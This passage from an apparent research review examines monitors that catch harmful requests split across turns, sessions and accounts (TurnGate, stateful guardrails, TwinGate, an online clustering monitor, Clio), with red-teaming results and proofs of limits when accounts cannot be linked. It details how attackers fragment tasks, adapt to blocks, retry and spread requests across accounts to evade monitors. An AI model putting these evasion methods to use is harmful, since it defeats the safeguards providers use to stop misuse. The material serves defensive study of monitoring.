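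TurnGate still blocked one harmless conversation in six. That rate would be too high for live traffic, even though ordinary conversations would presumably trigger it less often. Versions trained and tested on a single subject blocked only 3% of harmless conversations in chemistry and 7% in cybersecurity. However, the chemistry version missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for the cybersecurity version.

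Attackers who adapted to the blocks also did better, with a success rate against TurnGate of 26% after one round of attempts and nearly 68% after five. The test let attackers return to an earlier point after a block and try another route. A provider could make this harder by suspending accounts after a block or two, but at this false-positive rate it would also suspend many honest users.

### Measuring drift, disclosure and compliance

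A monitor can also track a few simple numbers as a conversation develops. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the term conversational risk accumulation for conversations that become unsafe through a series of acceptable turns. They measure three signals:

- *S*₁, semantic drift, is how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. An encoder turns the purpose and a summary of the current state into lists of numbers, **e**₀ and **e**ₜ, and *S*₁ = 1 − cos(**e**₀, **e**ₜ).
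- *S*₂, information accumulation, is how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, weighted by sensitivity. A nearly complete profile counts for much more than a single fact.
- *S*₃, the compliance gradient, is how quickly refusals are becoming rarer over the last few turns.

After rescaling the signals, they combine them by default as

score = 0.35*S*₁ + 0.45*S*₂ + 0.20*S*₃.

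This formula wouldn't help the bakery much. All the rival's questions are about cake, so the conversation hardly drifts. The chatbot never refuses, so refusals can't become rarer. Only *S*₂ might rise, and only if someone had told the system to track the parts of a recipe.

The formula also did badly in tests on synthetic conversations with eight user turns each, where its AUC was 0.60. It ranked harmful conversations below harmless ones when the attack consisted of gathering facts about a person. The harmless conversations in that group were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and mentioned more names and places, which the system counted as disclosures.

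A small neural network trained on the same signals and a few other features reached an AUC of 0.993. Mishra and colleagues suspected that it had memorised the sentence templates behind the conversations. When they had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates and then retrained and retested the network, its AUC fell to 0.829. Another version, trained to ignore which type of attack a conversation contained, scored 0.919 with both the original and the reworded templates. Neither version could reliably recognise a type of attack that was missing from its training data. After training on four of the five attack types in an expanded set, the first network had an AUC of 0.34 on the fifth, fragmented requests, which is worse than guessing.

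Mishra and colleagues also tested two small guard models on the full transcripts, and both were almost perfect, with AUCs of 0.996 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 0.992 for Qwen3Guard 0.6B. They then tested both models on 750 attacks from an earlier collection of human-written prompts and 222 ordinary conversations of the same length. Llama Guard's AUC fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. But the paper also reports that Qwen3Guard would have to flag every harmless conversation to catch 90% of these attacks. That is impossible for a monitor with an AUC above 0.95, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

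### Why the scores differ so much

Llama Guard appears almost perfect in one test and almost useless in another, partly because the studies measure success differently. Mishra and colleagues report AUC, whereas Feng and colleagues and Shen and colleagues count how often the guard model gives its normal verdict of "unsafe". A guard model could rank harmful conversations above harmless ones fairly well, which is what AUC measures, and still call nearly all of them safe.

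The attacks also differ in how openly they reveal their purpose. In the fragmented conversations that Mishra and colleagues generated, the last turn asks the model to combine the pieces. A guard model that reads the whole transcript can find the harmful purpose there, but attackers who combine the answers themselves never make that request.

The third difference is what the monitor has to decide. Guard models are trained to classify text into categories of harmful content, and a list of harmless requests fits none of them, however long it is. A prompted monitor can be told to consider what someone could do with all the answers together. This seems to be why prompted models did well on DecomposedHarm while guard models did badly on Feng and colleagues' tasks, although nobody has run both on the same tasks with the same limit on false positives. Llama Guard still missed 99% of the attacks when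 Shen and colleagues had another model summarise each conversation for it.

Prompting alone does not guarantee detection either, since GPT-5.2 missed 79% of the attacks in the same test when it had the full conversation. Good instructions help most when something in the transcript shows the purpose of the requests.

### What synthetic transcripts leave out

Language models wrote most of the conversations in these tests, which may make harm easier or harder to detect than it would be with real users. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, one model wrote all the agent's messages for the decomposition attacks, and another labelled the message where each harm window begins. A model from a different company labelled 40 of the transcripts and chose the same message in 27. Some of the badly timed flags may therefore reflect doubtful labels.

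Synthetic harmless users are a bigger problem because they usually have one task and pursue it in order. A real customer might discuss an allergy, complain about a delivery and return a week later to ask about baking at home. No benchmark here measures how often honest people happen to collect the same facts as an attacker, although that frequency determines how many of them a session monitor would flag.

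Thresholds set on synthetic conversations can also fail on real ones. Mishra and colleagues ran one version of their network on 1,000 real chatbot conversations that people had shared online. It flagged all of them at the threshold set on synthetic data, 0.476, and none at 0.492. They therefore recommend setting the threshold on real conversations, but these two values are so close that a small change in how people write could bring all the false alarms back.

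Fixed transcripts also can't show what attackers will do once they know about the monitor. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good results on their benchmark don't show how a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary. TurnGate's results against attackers who adapted suggest that this limitation matters a great deal.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

An attacker can easily avoid a session monitor by starting a new conversation for every question. If all the conversations come from one account, the provider can still search that account's history. The history may contain hundreds of requests, most of them irrelevant, so the monitor must select which ones to read.

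Brown and colleagues (2025) first tried a rolling window, which contains only the most recent requests. The classifier's reading limit kept the window below 100 requests. The method worked well when about half of the attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker who sends enough harmless requests can push the earlier fragments out of the window.

They then replaced the window with a buffer of the user's 30 most suspicious requests, regardless of age. The version of Llama Guard they had trained on fragments scores each request alone. A classifier reads the buffer, with the most harmful request first, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider denies all the user's further requests.

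To see the difference, suppose the window and the buffer each hold three requests and the rival baker has sent eight. The scores are invented.

| Request | Suspicion score | In the window? | In the buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening hours | 0.02 | No | No |
| 2. Ingredients | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| 3. Gift cards | 0.01 | No | No |
| 4. Amount of sugar and fat | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| 5. Parking | 0.01 | No | No |
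| 6. Sunday opening | 0.02 | Yes | No |
| 7. Oven time | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Delivery charges | 0.03 | Yes | No |

A classifier that reads the window receives one question about baking and two routine ones. With the buffer, it receives three parts of the same recipe together, and further questions about parking won't remove them from the buffer.

Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama 3 70B read the buffer, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, trained Llama Guard. They attribute the difference to the larger model making better use of what it reads. Llama Guard's starting figure matches its score on single fragments, so the test seems to compare judging requests with judging users. Because these are different tasks, the improvement is only a rough guide to how much the buffer helps.

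When the attacker mixed in enough harmless requests, the buffer still became less effective, and the false-positive rate rose significantly for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried. A likely reason is that honest users with long histories also have some suspicious-looking requests. Suppose that 2% of an honest customer's questions score above 0.3. A customer who has asked ten questions has less than a 0.1% chance of having at least three such questions, but one who has asked 400 has a 99% chance. That customer's buffer of three will then contain only suspicious-looking questions, like the rival's. A classifier has to detect that the honest customer's questions don't fit together, and the simulated users may not train it well for this because the researchers filled their histories by random sampling.

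The buffer also depends on a stateless monitor noticing fragments. If the oven question had scored 0.01, as it might for a home baker, it would never have entered the buffer. The defence works only for fragments that look at least slightly suspicious on their own. It also works only if the attacker keeps using one account. A rival who asks about ingredients from one account, sugar from another and oven time from a third leaves a single relevant question in each buffer.

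## Tests of monitors that link requests across accounts

To catch an attacker who uses several accounts, a monitor has to compare requests from different users. Brown and colleagues (2026) describe three things that make this hard. The monitor has to find a few disguised requests among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. It has to find them before the model answers, because after that the attacker has the information. It also has to keep evidence from millions of users without slowing down most of them.

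Brown and colleagues based a test attack on a 2025 espionage campaign. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b directs GPT-5.2 agents that work from separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by agents. On ten hard cybersecurity exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. However, the stronger open-weight model GLM-5 solved 90% alone, so an attacker who could run it would have had little to gain from GPT-5.2.

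### The online stateful monitor

The defence that Brown and colleagues propose handles each request as it arrives, in five steps:

1. Score. A standard monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Embed. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
3. Match. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. If the closest centre is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
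4. Accumulate. Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. Escalate. In a few cases, a language model reads the current conversation together with the most suspicious ones in the buffer, and then allows or refuses the request. All other requests go straight through.

The last step can be triggered by a request that looks fairly suspicious by itself, though not enough for the monitor to refuse it outright, or by a cluster that has collected enough evidence from several sessions. To assess a cluster, the monitor adds up the *k* highest scores in the buffer and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It also requires *k* conversations above a minimum score, so a single alarming conversation can't make a whole cluster look suspicious.

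Suppose the bakery uses this monitor with *k* = 3. A conversation joins a cluster if the similarity is at least 0.7, and a cluster triggers a review if its three highest scores add up to more than 1 and each is at least 0.25. The rival controls accounts A, C and E, and honest customers own the other two. All the numbers are invented.

| Request | Account | Suspicion score | Closest cluster (similarity) | Result |
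|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of the cake | A | 0.30 | None yet | Starts cluster 1 |
| Gift cards | B | 0.01 | Cluster 1 (0.15) | Starts cluster 2 |
| Sugar and fat in the cake | C | 0.35 | Cluster 1 (0.82) | Joins cluster 1, total 0.65 |
| Parking | D | 0.01 | Cluster 2 (0.40) | Starts cluster 3 |
| Oven time for the cake | E | 0.40 | Cluster 1 (0.79) | Joins cluster 1, total 1.05, review |

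The reviewing model therefore gets all three of the rival's questions at once. Its instructions are to treat offensive steps that recur across sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and to allow a request when the evidence is isolated, educational or defensive. But three customers who admired the same cake could have sent the same three questions, and nothing in the cluster would distinguish them from the rival.

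#### What each request costs

The simplest way to find related requests is to sort all past conversations into clusters again whenever a new one arrives. With *N* past conversations and vectors of length *d*, the work grows as *dN*². Comparing the new conversation with every past one takes work proportional to *dN*, which is still too slow for live traffic. The online monitor compares it only with the *M* cluster centres, so the cost of a request at time *t* is

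*T*ₜ = O(1) + O(*dM*ₜ + *M*ₜ log *M*ₜ) + *q*ₜ*C*.

The terms have these meanings:

- O(1) is the cost of the standard monitor, which doesn't depend on how many other users there are.
- *dM*ₜ is the cost of comparing the new vector with every cluster centre, and *M*ₜ log *M*ₜ is the cost of sorting the results.
- *C* is the cost of the review by a language model. *q*ₜ is 1 if the request triggers a review and 0 if it doesn't.

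With a million past conversations, 2,000 clusters and vectors of 1,000 numbers, a full re-clustering would take on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. Comparing the new conversation with every past one would take a billion, and comparing it with just the cluster centres would take 2 million. Sorting adds only about 22,000.

The review is much slower than the matching, but few users have to wait for a review. Brown and colleagues measured delays close to those of the standard monitor for about 99% of requests. The system's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

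### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 of their distributed attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different records. The attacks were attempts to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which people practise breaking into systems. Many such exercises are legitimate, but the test policy forbade them so that the researchers had something realistic to detect. Both the standard and the stateful monitor used GPT-4.1 mini to make their judgements.

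| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better at both traffic levels. Its recall was at least 81% with less harmless traffic and 66% with more, but part of this drop comes from a stricter threshold. With the looser threshold in the last row, it still caught 85% of campaigns but refused 4.3% of harmless conversations.

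Brown and colleagues conclude that the advantage over the standard monitor persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The published figures don't clearly show this narrowing, since the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower traffic level and 11 at the higher one. With 50 attacks, 11 points is only five or six of them.

Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 1.47%, would be high for a live service. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, it would mean refusing about 400 harmless ones. The rate is also about thirty times the share of production traffic that Anthropic's cascade with a probe refused.

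#### Time to detection

The stateful monitor is also meant to catch attacks earlier. Brown and colleagues count the attacker's turns before the first refusal of a harmful turn. With a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation, their measure of time to detection was 25.4 turns for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the standard one, a reduction of about 30%.

This result may not mean that the stateful monitor catches attacks sooner. The measure, TTD99, counts a missed campaign at its full length, and its name suggests that it is the 99th percentile. If so, it mostly reflects how long the missed campaigns were, because the two monitors missed 15% and 32% of campaigns in this comparison.

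A refusal also doesn't end a campaign, because the attacker can reword the request or send it from another account, unless the provider also investigates the accounts in the cluster.

### Two months of red-teaming

Six of the paper's authors spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could look up the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally can't.

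The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Related fragments sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster collected enough evidence and the review came late. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues matched each request to a set of related clusters instead of one. They also removed duplicates from the buffers and sorted the buffers' contents by suspicion.

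The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which attackers tried to manipulate the reviewing model, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. For distributed attacks, the paper shows how the flag rate rises as related activity builds up in other sessions, but doesn't give an overall rate.

The rate rose in the same way for ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People who develop a jailbreak try many similar versions, often from several accounts, and the monitor groups these attempts together. Adding text from the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. These results are a practical argument for linking accounts even if distributed attacks turn out to be rare.

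However, the red-teamers worked in isolated copies of the monitor's memory, which they could reset. If those copies contained little harmless traffic, related attempts stood out more easily than they would on a busy service. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### TwinGate

This design clusters fragments only if they resemble one another. The rival's questions all mention the same cake, but fragments of other tasks may share no topic. A general embedding model might place a question about the price of cardamom near other questions about prices and far from a question about oven times. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *TwinGate* by training an embedding model, or encoder, to group fragments by purpose.

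TwinGate also assumes that accounts and network addresses are useless as evidence because attackers can change them. It therefore treats all requests as one anonymous stream and uses only their text.

#### Training an encoder to group by purpose

The training data contains complete harmful requests and the fragments that other models split them into. For each harmful text *i*, training reduces the loss

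*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / *τ*)].

Here *z*ᵢ is the vector of text *i*, and the product of two vectors measures their similarity. *P*(*i*) is the set of other texts in the training batch that serve the same harmful goal as text *i*, and *p* runs over this set. *j* runs over every text in the batch except *i*, including the harmless ones. The constant *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

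Suppose a batch holds two fragments of one harmful task and two harmless questions, and *τ* is 0.1. If the fragments have a similarity of 0.1 and the harmless questions have similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 to the first fragment, the loss is about 1.55. If training raises the similarity between the fragments to 0.8 and leaves the rest unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.003. The encoder can therefore reduce the loss by moving fragments of one task closer together and harmless texts away from them.

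The formula never pulls harmless texts toward each other, which is why Sun, Li and colleagues call the method asymmetric. When they also pulled harmless texts into groups, the results were much worse.

Training uses the complete harmful request to link its pieces. The questions about cardamom and oven times have little to do with each other, but each is related to the request for the recipe. If training moves both close to that request, they also end up close to each other. The complete requests appear only in training, because a real attacker would never send them.

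#### Deciding with two encoders

The name TwinGate refers to a second encoder that gets no such training. This frozen encoder measures ordinary similarity of meaning, and it restrains false alarms. A new request goes through two checks:

1. If the frozen encoder finds an earlier request that is nearly identical in meaning, the new request inherits its verdict.
2. Otherwise, if the trained encoder finds any earlier request whose purpose is similar enough, TwinGate blocks the new one. If there is none, the request passes.

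TwinGate then stores both vectors and the verdict for later comparisons. When the rival asks about ingredients, TwinGate may have no related request in memory, in which case it lets the question pass. The trained encoder then places the question about sugar close to the one about ingredients, and TwinGate blocks it. If a thousand other customers ask about opening hours, TwinGate gives their questions the same verdict as the first one, however the trained encoder would group them.

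Inheritance can also help an attacker. If an honest customer has already asked about the ingredients and received an answer, the rival's version of the question will inherit that permission.

One related request is enough for a block. Sun, Li and colleagues tested stricter rules that require more, at a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

| Related earlier requests needed | Attacks interrupted | Average position of the first blocked fragment |
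|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With the rule they chose, an attacker receives about 1.65 answers on average before the first block. Waiting for more evidence lets more answers through and misses more attacks. But acting on one earlier request means two honest strangers may be enough to cause a false alarm, if each happens to ask for a different part of the same thing.

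#### Dataset and results

Sun, Li and colleagues built a dataset of more than 3.62 million requests. It includes 603,842 unrelated harmless requests and the fragments of 250,625 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three models split both kinds of task, so TwinGate's encoder couldn't separate them by writing style. The researchers kept all fragments of each task in the same part of the data and tested TwinGate on tasks that were not in its training data.

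TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a window of recent requests blocked over 10% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked far fewer harmless requests, but caught many fewer attacks than TwinGate did at the same false-positive rate.

Training the encoder accounts for much of the result. When Sun, Li and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a larger general-purpose one, performance dropped sharply. This gives reason to doubt that Brown and colleagues' monitor, which uses general embeddings, would group fragments that share no topic. The agents in Brown and colleagues' tests worked on the same target, which may have made their requests easier to group.

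Performance fell only slightly when the researchers left one of the three splitting models out of training and tested TwinGate on that model's fragments alone. This is weaker evidence than a test on an entirely new attacker, because the training data still included fragments from another model in the same family, Qwen3.

#### Speed and memory

TwinGate needs no language model to review its decisions, and its encoders have about 400 million parameters. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. The monitors built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters handled about 200 requests per second on the same hardware.

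Memory is a tighter limit. One processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could store about 6 million past requests before searches slowed drastically. At 1,700 requests per second, that is about an hour of traffic. Adding hardware would extend this window, but an attacker could wait longer between fragments.

To save space, TwinGate merges similar old requests into one vector and deletes the merged vectors that have gone longest without a match. In a test with fragments spaced as far apart as possible, it worked nearly as well with room for a quarter of all requests as with unlimited memory. It did noticeably worse at 15% and poorly at 10%.

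#### Attackers who know the design

An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. This is better than a recall of 76% would suggest, because the attacker made many failed attempts, and each one stayed in memory and made the next easier to recognise. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded at most 18% of the time, even with full knowledge of the encoders. Attempts to make TwinGate block honest users by filling its memory with misleading requests did not raise the false-positive rate.

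Sun, Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that long attacks become impractical. Each new fragment has to avoid resembling all the earlier ones. If each earlier fragment rules out a share γ of the usable wordings, finding wording number *i* takes on the order of

1 / (1 − γ)ⁱ⁻¹

attempts. With γ at one half, the seventh fragment would take about 64 attempts, which is easy for a program. With γ at 0.9, it would take a million. The argument is therefore only as strong as the value of γ, and it also assumes that each earlier fragment rules out wordings independently of the others.

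### Comparing the two designs

| | Online stateful monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| How it finds related requests | General embeddings | Encoder trained on harmful tasks |
| Evidence needed for a block | A language model's review of suspicious conversations | One earlier request with a similar purpose |
| Attacks in the test | Agents working on cybersecurity exercises | Fragments of harmful requests from public collections |
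| Harmless traffic | Records of coding agents and web chats | General instructions, whole and split |
| Recall | 66% | More than 76% |
| False-positive rate | 1.47% of conversations | Less than 0.2% of requests |

The recall for Brown and colleagues' monitor comes from the test with a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation. TwinGate seems to catch more attacks, but its much lower false-positive rate is per request. If each request has a 0.2% chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a conversation with ten requests has about a 2% chance of at least one wrongful block. That is slightly worse than the rate for Brown and colleagues' monitor, and conversations with agents can be much longer, which would raise the chance further.

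The harmless traffic also makes both tests easier than real use. Sun, Li and colleagues removed every harmless request that a version of Llama Guard flagged, which excluded many of the honest questions most likely to cause false alarms. Their harmful tasks came from collections of dangerous requests, while the harmless ones came from general instruction sets, so an encoder could do well partly by learning which subjects are dangerous.

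Duplicates were also removed from the data, although people on a real service often ask the same thing. TwinGate's frozen encoder exists mainly to handle repeated questions, so the test gives little information about how well inheritance works in practice.

The harmless traffic in Brown and colleagues' test was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks. In its instructions, they warn the reviewing model that the policy can block legitimate defensive security work, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens because it has no separate group of honest security professionals.

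Neither study used matched controls. Sun, Zhao and colleagues later tested adapted versions of both designs with such controls, and neither version stopped any attacks while staying within the limits on false blocks.

### The privacy cost

A monitor that links accounts uses one person's requests to judge another's. In Brown and colleagues' design, a language model may read stored conversations from several customers before deciding whether to answer one of them. The model can also refuse a legitimate request because of what other customers have asked. TwinGate stores vectors instead of text, which makes its records harder to read casually, though a vector can still reveal something about the original text. Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such records indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

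Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is designed to find patterns across users without exposing individuals. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the researchers detected no private data in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars.

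These protections remove much of the information a provider needs to stop a campaign. A rival's three accounts would form a group too small for Clio to keep, and a general description of a larger group wouldn't tell the bakery which accounts to suspend. For safety work, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* makes the same distinction between the two versions.

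The safety version of Clio has found real abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. These accounts made many similar requests, whereas a careful fragmentation attack may involve only a few dissimilar requests. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also took no automatic action on its results, because a suspicious cluster may include innocent users.

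Clio may leak private information even with its full protections. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic patient chats in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only aggregated results, and Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

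The auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they had simulated. They argue that only formal privacy guarantees would be enough, and mention Urania, a system that offers them. Tamkin and colleagues had thought such guarantees were difficult to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions.

#### Keeping the data

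Linking requests over time also requires a provider to keep a record of them, which many businesses don't want. In June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including for organisations that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic argued that it had to analyse activity across multiple requests to identify sophisticated misuse. The policy led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models.

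Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's August test of another approach, Private Safety Processing. The system is supposed to find patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without OpenAI retaining the data.

Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring with the option to store the monitoring data in customer-controlled cloud systems. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

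These arrangements make it easier to link accounts within one company than across several. If the rival baker sent each question through a different company's account, the provider could connect them only if each company's monitoring passed on information that the provider could compare. A single warning that a request looked suspicious would not be enough, because the questions about ingredients, sugar and oven time might never trigger one.

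## Limits on defence when accounts cannot be linked

Two accounts at the same provider can be as hard to connect as two accounts at different providers. In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues examined how well any monitor could do if the provider can't detect anything linking an attacker's accounts. They proved several limits and then tested existing monitors against them.

The only information the ideal monitor lacks is who will combine the answers. It has unlimited computing power and the full history of requests, including which ones the service can link through accounts, timing, routing or other records. It can also have exact information about what each request would provide. Any limit on this monitor also applies to weaker ones, because it could ignore its extra information and copy their decisions.

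### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose three accounts with no visible connection ask the bakery about ingredients, sugar and oven time. The accounts could all belong to the rival, who pools the answers, or they could belong to three honest customers who have never met. The wording, order and timing of the requests are the same in both cases.

Any monitor must then act the same way in both worlds. When the first request arrives, it has the same information in each, so it makes the same decision (assuming that any random numbers it uses are also the same). Its records therefore still match when the second request arrives, and the same reasoning applies to that request and every later one. If it allows all three questions, the rival gets the recipe in the first world, but nobody gets it in the second. Blocking every request would stop the rival, but the monitor still couldn't tell whether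 there was one.

Further analysis of the requests doesn't help. Draft answers, embeddings and suspicion scores all come from the same requests, so they are also the same in both worlds.

However, this argument shows only that a monitor can't be certain, and the two worlds need not be equally likely. If honest customers hardly ever ask all three questions in the same week, the bakery can assume an attack and will rarely be wrong. The harm from guessing depends on how many honest people ask for the same things as the attacker.

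### The cost of stopping an attacker who tries once

Suppose that in one month 20 honest customers ask about ingredients, 12 about sugar and 4 about oven time, while the rival asks each question once. The bakery can stop the rival by refusing to answer any one of the three questions. Refusing the question about oven time affects the fewest honest customers, because the bakery would turn away only five people, the rival and four honest customers.

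The bakery could also refuse just one of the five, chosen at random. If nothing distinguishes the rival from the others, this stops the rival 20% of the time and turns away an honest customer the other 80%. Stopping the rival with probability *r* therefore means turning away 4*r* honest customers on average, however the bakery chooses whom to refuse.

Sun and colleagues extend this reasoning to many tasks. The lowest attack success that any monitor can achieve is

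attack success = max(0, 1 − *B* / *D*).

*B* is the average number of matched controls that the monitor may block during a campaign. *D* is the number of matched controls for each task's least-matched fragment, summed over all tasks. The recipe is the bakery's only secret, so *D* is 4. If the bakery accepts turning away one honest customer on average, the rival succeeds 75% of the time.

Attack success here means success on the task that the monitor protects least well. A simple monitor reaches the limit by making one random choice per campaign. With probability *B* / *D*, it blocks every request for the cheapest fragment of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

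The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The attacker asks for each fragment once and never retries.
- The attacker can't complete a task in any other way.
- No request counts as a matched control for more than one task.
- Nothing visible makes one request for a fragment more likely than another to be the attacker's.

The last assumption is the most important. If the rival's questions were worded oddly or always came at night, the bakery could do better than the formula allows. The third assumption matters less. In the researchers' data, letting tasks share 80% of their fragments reduced the cost of stopping every task by about a quarter, because one block could then stop several tasks.

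The paper's main dataset has 91 harmful tasks, which need 365 fragments in total. With one matched control for each fragment, stopping every task means blocking at least one control per task, so *D* is 91, or 24.9% of the 365 controls. If the monitor may block only 1% of the controls, *B* is 3.65 and attack success is 96%.

The real dataset has 11,393 matched controls, 10 to 53 for each fragment. *D* is 1,998, so stopping every task means blocking 17.5% of the controls. If the defence may block only 1% of them, attack success stays at about 94%. These percentages don't change if honest demand for every fragment doubles, but twice as many people lose their answers.

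### Honest users who come back

The figure of 17.5% applies when every honest request comes from a new account, as the attacker's requests do. It falls sharply if the defender can recognise honest users. Suppose all the honest questions about oven time come from a cookery school, which uses one account and asks about a different cake every week. The bakery can refuse the first question from an unfamiliar account and answer the later ones. The school then misses only one answer, while the rival, who uses a new account for each question, gets none.

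In the most favourable grouping that Sun and colleagues tested, this rule stopped every attack while blocking only about 0.80% of matched controls, or roughly one control for each of the 91 tasks. In the worst grouping, the requests were the same and the monitor had equally accurate information about what each would provide. Only the honest users' accounts were different, but the rule blocked more than 20 times as large a share of the controls.

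The researchers also generated 800 random groupings between these extremes. With 1% of controls blocked, the median attack success was 80%, and in nine out of ten groupings it was between 36% and 91%. They chose how to generate these groupings, so the figures don't show what a monitor would achieve on a real service. A provider could measure how often its own honest users return, but no public dataset records this for the capabilities that attackers want.

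### When the attacker can retry

If attackers can repeat a blocked request, the monitor has to block every attempt at a fragment to stop the task. Honest users retry too, and since the monitor can't tell them apart from the attacker, it has to block their attempts as well. If everyone gives up after *R* attempts, the lowest achievable attack success is

max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d* [*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*])).

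*β* is the share of honest requests that the monitor blocks, counting retries. *d* plays the same role as *D* but is a share of honest users' original requests instead of a count. With *d* = 0.0506, which matches the median grouping above, and *β* = 1%, two attempts give

1 − 0.01 / (0.0506 × 1.99) ≈ 0.90.

The next table applies the formula to 1,000 honest customers. In each row, the monitor can afford about ten wrongful blocks.

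| Attempts allowed | Honest customers refused every time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 90% |
| 5 | 2 | 96% |
| 16 | 0.6 | 99% |

If each customer makes one attempt, the monitor can refuse ten customers with ten blocks. If each makes five attempts, refusing a customer takes five blocks, so the monitor can refuse only two and has to let more requests through, including more of the attacker's.

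Retries also remove most of the benefit of being able to recognise customers. In the most favourable grouping, a monitor that blocks 1% of honest requests can stop every attack if the attacker gets only one attempt. Attack success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

These increases depend on counting blocked requests. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts honest users who never get an answer. If *f* is the share of honest users this happens to, the limit is max(0, 1 − *f* / *d*), which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. At *f* = 1%, attack success stays at 80%. Five refusals are more annoying than one but probably not five times as harmful, so the true harm lies between the two versions.

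An attacker can also learn from which requests get through, and changing how wrongful blocks are counted doesn't remove this advantage. In simulations, an automated attacker that learned only from the monitor's allow-or-block decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that didn't adapt. The provider learns much less from the same decisions because it never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user.

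### Retesting existing monitors

Real monitors may fall well short of the ideal one. To measure the gap, the researchers needed harmful tasks whose completion a computer could check. They started with synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose, and ran them only in an isolated test environment. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and the parts the service supplied separately worked both individually and together.

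Of 491 tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 of these had enough matched controls for the main dataset. Language models wrote the controls by giving each fragment an innocent context. A control counted only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's fragment.

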